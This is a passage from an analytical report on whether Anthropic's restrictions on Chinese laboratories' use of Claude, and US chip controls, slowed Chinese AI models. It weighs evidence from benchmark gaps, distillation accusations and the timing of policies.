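The evidence so far is mixed. The resale market supports the third prediction in the first column, and Alibaba's switch to its own tool, Qoder, supports the prediction beside it. Both can be true because a company may adopt Qoder while some of its programmers pay for Claude themselves. On chips, China AI Dispatch relayed an analyst's claim that domestic suppliers had 41% of new training clusters in China in early 2026, up from under 5% two years before. The newsletter could not verify the figure, and chips could still be scarce even if domestic suppliers' share of a restricted market has grown.

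The lag in months is the most direct test, but it can also grow for reasons unrelated to the restrictions. 祁 cited an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. If American and Chinese laboratories had both been gaining 14 points a year on Epoch's index, and the Americans then sped up to 27 while the Chinese stayed at 14, the gap would widen by 13 points in a year without any slowdown in China.

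The second prediction is more informative because it concerns the Chinese laboratories' own progress. If MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba slowed down but laboratories that distilled less did not, that would suggest that losing Claude had hurt those three. A slowdown at all the laboratories would point to a shared cause, such as a lack of chips.

### Separating Anthropic's rules from the chip controls

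Chip controls affect how much computing power Chinese laboratories have for training and serving customers, whichever models they learn from, while Anthropic's rules restrict access only to its own models. Even with perfect enforcement, the laboratories could have learned from other companies' models, since the September advisory also accused the Chinese companies of extracting answers from GPT, Gemini and Grok. Any effect of Anthropic's rules alone should therefore be strongest in skills for which laboratories particularly sought out Claude, such as agentic coding.

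So far that pattern has not appeared. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding in June 2026, nine months after Anthropic introduced its ownership rule, according to ChinaTechNews. During those months Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the overall gap fell to 6%, from between 10% and 15% earlier. The ownership rule and American chip controls were both in force throughout, so neither had stopped Chinese models from catching up by that measure. They may still have slowed that progress, and Anthropic was enforcing its rule loosely enough for Ant and ByteDance to keep supplying or paying for Claude.

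The second half of 2026 is a poor basis for comparison because too much changed at once. Anthropic closed accounts in July and September and described its new distillation defences in October, while OpenAI was also acting against distillation. In November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index in the same weeks.

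Training also takes time, so models released by early December could have used answers that laboratories had collected from Claude before the summer. Laboratories can keep using those answers as long as they are useful. The effect of the new defences should become clearer in 2027, when Chinese laboratories release models whose training began after October.
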